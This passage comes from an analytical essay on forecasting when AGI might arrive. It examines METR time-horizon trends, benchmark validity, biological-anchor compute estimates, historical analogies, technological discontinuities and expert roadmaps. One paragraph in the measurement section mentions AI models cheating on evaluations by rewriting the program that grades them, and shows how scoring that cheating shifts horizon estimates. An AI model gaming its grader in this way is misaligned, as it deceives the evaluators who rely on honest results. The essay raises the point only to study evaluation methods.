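The second version of METR's task suite barely changed the result for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of the time, whose horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. It did change the trend, as the table shows. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit, helps explain why. The audit is a single-author preprint, so its results need checking, but the relevant result is simple.

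Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions. Systems that were one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one (fitted slope 1.206, 95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). Stretching the scale by that much should shorten every doubling time by the same factor. Dividing 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the 131 and 89 that METR found. So most of the difference between the two versions' trends probably comes from the new tasks rather than from faster progress.

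METR also thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, so the two versions estimate slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better overall and may well be right, but a forecaster still can't treat 89 days as the true pace and 109 days as an old mistake.

A doubling also needn't mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

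This flat stretch doesn't explain the recent speed-up. GPT-4 was near its start and o1 was already past its end, yet horizons have grown faster since o1 than they did between those two models. The flat stretch is still a reason for caution about month-long tasks, because nobody knows whether the next stretch of the scale is flat or steep.

Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the slope of METR's time horizon trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks where METR had to guess the time because no person had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the slope stays the same, and at 131 days per doubling a factor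 of 2.3 moves the date when the horizon reaches one month by about five months. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score cheating, such as when a model rewrites the program that grades it. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 eight-hour tasks but cheats on 10 of the 60, and that b is 1 in the formula above. The same results would give a horizon of 12 hours if the evaluators count cheating as success, 8 hours if they count it as failure, and 10 hours if they exclude the ten tasks.

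The problem is worse for the longest tasks. Most tasks in METR's original suite took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A one-month task is ten times longer. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because, as Second Thoughts points out, each measurement takes a person-month. Three timings for each of 30 tasks would take seven and a half years of someone's work.

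METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The new tasks are far longer, but their human completion times are estimates, so the part of the scale that matters most for a one-month forecast has the least human data.

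### What drives the trend

A line on a chart gives no reason to expect that it will continue. One natural explanation for the rise is computing power. A forecaster who knew how horizons depend on computing power could predict them from how much of it companies will buy, rather than from the date alone. Costa tried to build such a forecast and found that the public record couldn't support it.

He collected data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He found an estimate of the computing power used in training for 43 of them and a METR horizon for 26, but only seven had both. This is because every system with a METR horizon was closed, meaning that its developer keeps the model private, while most of the estimates of computing power were for open systems. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked an estimate, including every one from 2026. The seven models with both measures are older and lie close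 to a line, but a forecaster who extends it to current models has to assume that their undisclosed computing power would fit the same pattern.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73 percent, came from METR. He warns against treating them as 52 independent confirmations, because they share tasks, methods and possibly mistakes. The percentage depends on which systems he selected, and he doesn't claim that they represent the field. It also depends on how he counted, since the 52 results are probably two horizons, at 50 and 80 percent, for each of 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58 percent. His warning would still apply, because one organisation would still supply more than half of the evidence.

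Outsiders could learn more if companies opened their records, and Anthropic recently did so in part when METR worked inside the company from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that share. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who concluded that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

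The disagreement affects how to extend the line. If AI is speeding up its own development, a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time may be too slow. If spending is responsible, the trend should slow when companies can no longer raise their budgets so quickly. Readers can't settle the disagreement from the published study because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

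### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Even a perfectly measured trend is only as useful as the test that produced it. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test read aloud in a noisy room has poor construct validity because it partly measures hearing.

SWE-bench Verified shows how this can go wrong in AI. A model writes code changes to solve 500 problems from real open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether each change works. Companies long cited their scores on it as evidence of how well their models could program. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI also found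 that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so adding a few points would not correct the result. Once models can solve almost all the other problems, the faulty ones also hold the score down, and a forecaster could mistake the limits of the test for a slowdown in AI progress.

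Code can also pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough to use. A news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

Recent reviews suggest that such problems are common. Costa, who reviewed 56 sources on measurement, describes audits in which faulty questions or irrelevant changes of phrasing moved scores without any change in the ability being tested. In another study, the same answers received different scores when researchers replaced the language model that graded them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found test material in the training data for many widely used benchmarks. They recommend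 tests that change every month and private test sets controlled by someone outside the AI companies. They also want independent researchers to attack the assumptions of influential forecasting models, as is done with climate models, and to compare the models' predictions with what later happens.

Time horizons have their own validity problem because METR uses human time to stand for difficulty. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls this premise flawed. The time a task takes a person doesn't always match its difficulty for a machine. Copying out a long table takes a person hours and a computer almost no time, while a person can see at a glance that a colleague is upset, which can be hard for a machine. METR's choice still works reasonably well within its set of software tasks, because AI systems fail more often on the ones that take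 people longer. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots beside each horizon so that readers can check whether this pattern holds when evaluators add longer tasks.

### Work that nobody can score

The last step of the extrapolation is to infer that a system which passes the threshold has the ability the forecaster cares about. This step is the hardest to defend because evaluators tend to leave out tasks they can't score.

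Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so artificial that the graph tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He draws much of his case from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, which leaves little room for judgement. The AI system doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone else. It rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result.

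A month of real work includes much of what this list leaves out. A programmer with a month to build a payment system may spend the first week finding out what the finance department wants, then discover in the third that two managers want different things. When she has finished, they may disagree about whether she did it well. Lee expects such complications to matter more as AI systems take on longer tasks. A benchmark author can write a month-long task without them, but it may then resemble a long exam more than a month at work.

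People also learn on the job. According to Naam, METR recognised that its human completion times come from generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times faster. An AI system that matches a newcomer on an eight-hour task may therefore be competing with an experienced employee who needs less than an hour. If the system can't retain what it learns on the job, it may never gain that experience.

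In its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two kinds of task, but the results are what the critics would have predicted, since developers can't easily train models on work that no program can check.

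Records of real work are another way to test the last step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents complete its internal research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

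METR's curve converts these figures into rough horizons. If each range is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is close to METR's pace, though from a much lower level. If that five-month doubling continued, the 50 percent horizon would reach the one-month task in about May 2029, more than a year after the latest date in the table. By the same calculation, the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so the agents improved much more at sometimes finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones. These estimates could be well off because each month has only two data points. This is especially true of the 80 percent horizons, which extend the curve far below two hours.

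Naam reaches a similar conclusion from fuller data. He estimates the 80 percent horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates of METR's horizon based on other benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times higher. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress, overestimated the horizon on real work more than a hundredfold. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts imply.

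Defenders of the trend can explain part of the gap. If specialists are up to ten times faster than METR's programmers, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of those programmers more than two hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Researchers may also give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold success rates down even as ability rises. Neither explanation is proven, but OpenAI could test both by asking METR's programmers to do a sample of its internal tasks and by giving new agents some of the tasks that old ones received in March.

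### Whether imperfect measures add up

A reasonable reply to the critics is that a forecast can rest on several measures. Sarma and colleagues think combining imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive number, and they consider the evidence stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. Similarly, a doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray, even though each could have another cause.

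Agreement among the measures adds less evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Survey respondents and traders in prediction markets read about the same benchmark results, so their forecast dates may move together in response to a single result. Some measures are more independent. *WeirdML Time Horizons* derives horizons from a different set of tasks than METR's, and a single curve closely fits its results for models from June 2023 to February 2026. The paper acknowledges that its analysis has no ground truth to check against. Both sets of tasks also leave out work that a program can't score. Their agreement is good evidence of fast progress on scorable tasks, but the two measures could agree just as closely if progress on everything else were slow.

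The company data are more useful because they could have contradicted the benchmarks. If AI systems had learned only to pass tests, success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI would probably not have doubled in seven months. The benchmarks therefore correctly showed that abilities were rising quickly, but greatly overstated the length of task that people could hand over. This supports the direction of the trend much better than any particular date. It also gives little support for inferring general intelligence from success on a month-long software task, since OpenAI's figures cover only AI research, a field close to the one METR tests.

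Costa would still allow dated forecasts if forecasters state the version of the test, the model and its tools, the data that connect the measure to whatever drives it, and how far their sources depend on each other. They would also have to decide in advance how to score the forecast. "METR's 50 percent horizon will pass 160 hours by June 2027, on tasks of the January 2026 kind" nearly meets that standard, though METR would need longer tasks to check it. "AI will do a month of anyone's work by June 2027" also needs an estimate of the chance that a system with such a horizon could cope with changing instructions, other people and unfamiliar problems. On present evidence that chance is well below one, and most published extrapolations omit it.

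## Analogies with other technologies and with nature

Benchmarks are of little use for forecasting work that nobody can score, but forecasters can still draw analogies with things that have already happened. When the Wright brothers took up flying in 1899, they had no aeroplane records to extrapolate, but they could look at birds. American Heritage quotes Orville as recalling that they could see nothing in a bird that people couldn't build on a larger scale. In a legal deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur said that people then treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and Orville disagreed because so many different kinds of animal could fly.

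They were right that flight was possible, but their argument didn't show when people would achieve it, and two years later Wilbur thought he wouldn't live to see it. Human brains likewise show that a physical system can be generally intelligent, but not when people will build one.

### What an analogy must supply

Suppose a town wants to know when its new bridge will open, and a councillor says that the next town's bridge took six years. To use this as evidence, the town needs to know what the two bridges have in common, such as their length, their builder or a soft riverbed.

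The analogy also needs a reason to think that the shared features determined how long the first bridge took. The shared riverbed is relevant if the builders spent four of the six years sinking piers into mud, but not if they spent those years in court with a landowner. Finally, someone has to look for counterexamples, such as a bridge on the same mud that opened after two years.

An analogy chosen without a systematic search of past technologies is weak evidence about whether AGI is near or far. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1 because there are so many technologies to choose from that an optimist and a pessimist can each find one that fits in either case.

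### Yudkowsky's argument from past inventions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on why AGI will have no "fire alarm" begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley put students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because people will be able to explain away every sign short of AGI itself.

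Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a clear sign before working on AI safety, because inventors have often thought their goal was decades away shortly before reaching it. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, so other people's ignorance is weak evidence about it. Tools also improve, and he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

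He also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One said that scores on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles, would not rise from 50 or 60 percent to 80 or 90. Within a few months a system reached about 70 percent, still below the predicted limit but closer to it.

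In Yudkowsky's view, people who say a goal is "fifty years away" usually mean that they don't see how to do it, which feels the same whether the goal is two years off or fifty. He doesn't claim that "fifty years away" means "two years away", since people have also said it about goals that really were fifty years away.

### Checking the Wright and Fermi stories

Yudkowsky writes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur did say something of the kind, but the wording varies:

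- Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* has him confessing to the "fifty years" remark, but gives no source.
- Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's own account, in which he predicted that people would fly, but not within the brothers' lifetime. The magazine Flying dates this recollection to about ten years after the event.
- Orville remembered "Not within a thousand years", and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both this version and the "lifetime" one.

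Every version supports Yudkowsky's basic point, but the circumstances weaken it. Wilbur was on his way home from a bad season in which the brothers' glider had produced too little lift, and his remark may reflect disappointment more than a considered forecast. Octave Chanute, an experienced engineer who had watched the flights, did see a sign of progress and assured the brothers that nobody had ever done better.

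Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi had been 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then spoke of a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10 percent.

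Giving something a 10 percent chance is different from calling it impossible. Fermi was also talking about something nobody had measured. News of fission had only just reached America, and Fermi later explained that a small difference in the number of neutrons might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. On 3 March 1939, about a month after the conversation, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in an afternoon. Fermi also found them in a separate experiment.

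Suppose that neutrons were certain to appear if a chain reaction was possible and had a 30 percent chance of appearing if it wasn't. Seeing them would then have raised Fermi's 10 percent to about 27 percent. Physicists therefore had an early sign, and they knew in advance what it would mean. AGI researchers have no comparable measurement. (Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later called nuclear power fifty years off, but says he didn't keep the citation.)

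Szilard's own history supports Yudkowsky's argument better. Szilard, the person most committed to the idea of a chain reaction, had applied for a patent on it in 1934 and spent years looking for an element that could sustain one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. The following month he learned of fission, the discovery that made a chain reaction practical, and reinstated the patent.

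### Whether people remember only the surprises

People rarely tell stories about the fusion researchers who correctly said in 1960 that fusion power was "decades away." If people retell only the surprises, a collection of those stories doesn't show how common surprises are.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a 20-sided die that someone rolls until it shows a 1. Before each roll, the correct forecast is an expected wait of 20 rolls, even if the next roll turns out to be a 1.

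Suppose 100 inventions each have a 2 percent chance of arriving in any year, so the expected wait for each is fifty years. About four will arrive within two years. Even though all 100 groups of inventors gave the best possible forecast, four of them will have said "fifty years" shortly before succeeding, and their remarks will end up in books. We would therefore expect stories like those of the Wrights and Szilard whether experts were too pessimistic or well calibrated.

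Yudkowsky claims that expert pessimism carries little information, not that experts usually put dates too late. The objection defeats the second claim but does less harm to the first. Suppose experts say "decades away" 95 percent of the time when a goal is far off and 80 percent of the time when it is near. Their saying so then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84, which lowers a 20 percent chance that the goal is near to about 17 percent. The anecdotes show that the 80 percent figure shouldn't be zero, but they can't show whether it should be 80 or 10. To estimate it, someone would have to collect forecasts from, say, the newspapers of 1900 without knowing which inventions later succeeded. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that computers beating people at Go might prove a reliable sign of AGI if we could watch a thousand Earths.

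### Brains, lifetimes and evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to get a date from biology in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She asked when someone could afford to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method has four steps:

1. Use biology to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020.
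2. Estimate how quickly better methods reduce that number.
3. Estimate how quickly computing gets cheaper and how much developers will spend on one system.
4. Find the year in which the largest affordable training run reaches the required size.

She started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. The table shows her main anchors, before some adjustments, and the weight she gave each.

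| Anchor | How the number arises | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years | 10^24 | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network | Size of the network × the training it would need, judging by existing networks | Roughly 10^30 to 10^36 | 65% |
| Evolution | 10^25 a second in all animals' nervous systems for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |

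She split the other 20 percent between an anchor based on the human genome and the possibility that every anchor was too low. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17 because they rest on different assumptions about how much of evolution developers would have to repeat. A child starts learning with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation it took to shape that brain, while the evolution anchor includes all of it.

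Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that a brain and a computer program can use a resource so differently that the amount one needs can't be inferred from the amount the other needs. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar argument to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Computers reached the speed Moravec had specified, but human-level AI didn't follow.

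Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was still useful for setting a loose upper limit on the date, because developers who could run a search as large as evolution's would probably find general intelligence even without a clever idea. That is a reasonable use of the evolution anchor, though a limit that high rules out very little.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo defended a more modest analogy, between AI and powered flight. Birds were complex, mysterious and efficient in 1900, he noted, yet powered flight came soon after engines could produce as much power for their weight as birds. Engineers didn't need to understand feathers, because a strong engine made up for a crude wing. If computing power is to AI what engine power was to flight, then the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are poor reasons to think AGI is far off, though people often cite them.

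Unlike most analogies, this one states the shared feature and explains why it mattered. But in 1901 the Wrights were struggling with lift and control on a glider with no engine, and a better engine wouldn't have solved either problem. Both sides can cite this history, since engine power wasn't enough, yet two bicycle makers solved the remaining problems in about two years.

### How the compute estimates look now

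Training runs have already passed the lifetime anchor. Google's PaLM used more than 10^24 operations in 2022, and Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the lifetime figure. By most accounts Grok 4 wasn't AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods developers used. Grok 4 fell short of the evolution anchor by a factor of 200 trillion. Newer systems are harder to place, since Costa found no public estimates for the closed 2026 models.

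Counting raw operations understates the progress, because the anchors assume the methods of 2020. Cotra expected better methods to halve the computing needed every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models the halving took about eight months. At that rate, methods became about 180 times as efficient in the five years before Grok 4, so its training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations using 2020 methods. That is just below the range for a brain-sized network, to which Cotra had assigned most of the weight in her forecast.

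The next few years will therefore test the method better than the last few did. If developers pass through the range from 10^30 to 10^36 and still have nothing like AGI, the most heavily weighted anchor will have failed, as the lifetime anchor did.

### Experiments with structured analogies

People usually stop after thinking of one analogy. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether a stricter procedure works better. In Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting*, an early version of the work, experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each is to the case being forecast, and match each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of that case. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers.

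Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions that the parties would make in eight conflicts. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Those using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, rising to 60 percent among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together made no difference to accuracy.

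In a companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) compared 106 forecasts by unaided experts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the 35 low-confidence ones.

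An improvement from 32 to 46 percent is useful, but most of the structured forecasts were still wrong. The 60 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure, because experts who know several similar conflicts firsthand might do better with any method. The experts also chose among a few possible decisions, which is easier than picking a year from the next century. Nobody has direct experience of a case that closely resembles the arrival of AGI.

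Still, forecasters of AGI could easily copy the procedure. They could write down several analogies and rate how similar each is to AGI before working out what date it implies, then have someone else combine them. That would make it harder to choose an analogy because of the date it implies.

### How often technologies jump

People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly often cite nuclear fission, which changed what explosives could do very quickly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in past technologies to find out how unusual such rapid changes are.

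The project measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new device raises it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was so clear that the break was unmistakable.

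The researchers found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one. That share is an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them.

The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. In 1945 nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the strength of TNT, which amounted to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, so a forecaster tracking cost might have seen no jump.

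Flight shows even more clearly that how sudden progress looks depends on the measure. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years ahead of trend, a 19-year jump in 1956. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and in one of the project's measures it put crossing speed centuries ahead of trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed couldn't affect the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross.

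Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. To cross the Atlantic, an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump. A similar threshold in AI might be the point where a system becomes reliable enough to work without supervision, since years of gradual improvement could then affect the economy all at once.

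The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition from 2010 to 2012, had no jumps of ten years or more. Two trends are too few to show much, and both predate today's general-purpose models. The method is also of little use for a test like ARC-AGI-3, which had no long record of scores before they rose sharply.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for jumps. Reading mostly the Wikipedia articles, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the sample, and guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of those. One commenter noted that AI Impacts had studied eight of the technologies on his list and confirmed jumps in three. Sempere's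 sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his quick judgements are less reliable than its measurements.

Another commenter in the same discussion checked the biological anchors forecast by imagining an AI version of the Manhattan Project, a secret American project that spent about $1 trillion when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending 10,000 times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, because computing for the largest systems was then growing so fast. Many of Cotra's other assumptions could change her date by more than that.

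### Two reference classes for AGI

A forecaster can compare AGI to an invention, like radar or the aeroplane, or to a learner, like a brain. Both analogies are defensible, but they lead to very different predictions of when AGI will arrive.

Sempere lists how long eleven technologies took to make their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the start of work on the technology, whichever came later. The waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. AI research began 70 years ago, in 1956, so the five shortest waits are already ruled out. The median of the other six is 137 years, which would put AI's first big jump in 2093.

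None of those six waits ended between years 70 and 80, but six cases are too few to justify a zero chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With no successes in six cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/8, or about 13 percent. This may be too high, since the list leaves out technologies that never jumped. Davidson's reference classes gave a central figure of 2.6 percent for the same period.

For systems that learn, the relevant quantity is computation. Suppose the required amount is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale between Grok 4's 10^29 operations in 2020 terms and evolution's 10^41. The midpoint is 10^35, a million times Grok 4's figure. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and better methods multiply that by nearly three. At the combined rate, roughly a factor of 13 a year, developers would reach the midpoint around the end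 of 2030. If growth on the logarithmic scale were half as fast from July 2025, they would reach it in mid-2036.

| | AGI as an invention | AGI as a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Eleven technologies that made a big jump | Human brains and the evolution that produced them |
| What sets the date | Years of work | Computing used in training |
| Middle date | 2093 | 2030, or 2036 with slower growth |
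| Chance by the end of 2036 | 13% | 53% with slower growth |
| Main weakness | Ignores what AI can already do | Assumes that enough computing is sufficient |

It makes more sense to combine the two classes' probabilities than to average their dates, because the average of 2093 and 2036, about 2064, is not especially likely under either class. A forecaster who gives the learner class a weight of 30 percent and the invention class 70 percent gets a 25 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With the weights reversed, she gets 41 percent. She should report the weights with the result, so that others can see how much her forecast depends on the choice of analogy.

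She should also say what would change the weights. If AGI mainly needs more computing, larger training runs should improve even the work that is hard to score. If it needs a new invention, some of that work should stay poor however much developers spend. In METR's November tests, for example, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Suppose she thinks that models trained with ten times as much computing have a 70 percent chance of designing useful evaluations if the learner class is right, and 30 percent if the invention class is right. Starting from equal weights, her forecast for 2036 is 33 percent. It should rise to 41 percent if those models succeed and fall to 25 percent if they don't.

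## Expert roadmaps

A forecaster who distrusts both analogies can ask the people trying to build the technology what they still have to do. Their answer is a roadmap, an ordered list of milestones. The kitchen builder plans to fit the pipes on Monday, the tiles by Wednesday and the worktops on Thursday, so that the customer can cook on Friday. Anyone who offers a schedule like this makes three claims, and each needs its own test.

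- **Each step can be done.** The test is to do it, or to do a small version of it. A builder who has never cut stone can try an offcut before promising worktops.
- **The steps together are enough.** The customer can look for a kitchen that has pipes, tiles and worktops but in which nobody can cook, perhaps because it has no electricity.
- **The order and the dates are right.** To test this in time to change her plans, the customer needs dates for the steps before Friday.

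For a new technology, the hardest part of a roadmap to test is whether its steps are enough to reach the goal, because nobody has a finished example to compare them with. A project can therefore meet its deadlines for years while following steps that won't reach the goal.

### An AGI roadmap with no agreed start or end

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to work on a roadmap. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) explains that a technology roadmap normally runs from a known starting point to a desired result, and that the group had neither. The researchers were working from different designs and had no shared definition of general intelligence.

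For the end point they settled on a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field: a system that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. For the start they borrowed from child development. They drew a landscape with two axes, one for the mental stages that Jean Piaget described in children and one for what children learn from other people, which Lev Vygotsky emphasised. Then they placed some proposed tests on it:

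- learning unfamiliar video games from the picture, the sound and the controller
- behaving like a young child in a real or virtual preschool
- passing the reading assessments that schoolchildren take
- watching a film and retelling it in words, or the reverse
- studying in a real high school class through an on-screen character
- making coffee in a stranger's house, as a robot

Nilsson's job test sits at the far corner as the seventh milestone.

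Adams and colleagues make almost none of the claims that someone planning to build general intelligence would make. They give no dates. They also refuse to put the abilities they list in order, because some researchers start with seeing and moving while others start with language and logic, and any fixed order would favour one camp. They think their list is most likely neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

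They do offer a rough rule for judging progress. If a system did well in several of the scenarios, on tasks covering 25 percent of their 14 areas of ability, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50 percent they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent that they were almost there. The rule assumes that the last few areas are not much harder than the others. It also fits badly with the theory of cognitive synergy, which Goertzel, a co-author, was defending at about the same time. If that theory is right, a real AGI project would show few of these abilities until late.

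The order in which children learn skills turned out to be a poor guide to AI. By 2023 language models were passing university-level exams, while no robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. This doesn't refute Adams and colleagues, who had warned against fixing an order, but it is hard to say what would. They gave no dates or order and didn't claim that the steps were enough, so almost any history of AI fits their roadmap. It therefore gives a forecaster little reason to prefer one date to another. It is more useful for its stated purpose of letting researchers with different designs compare their systems on the same tasks.

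### Brain emulation and productive nanosystems

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) had an easier target than artificial intelligence, for which they say nobody has a clear measure of how far away success is. To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it, turn the scan into a software model and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom define levels of success, from a complete list of the brain's parts to software whose activity resembles that of one particular person's brain more than anyone else's. They set aside further levels that depend on consciousness or personal identity.

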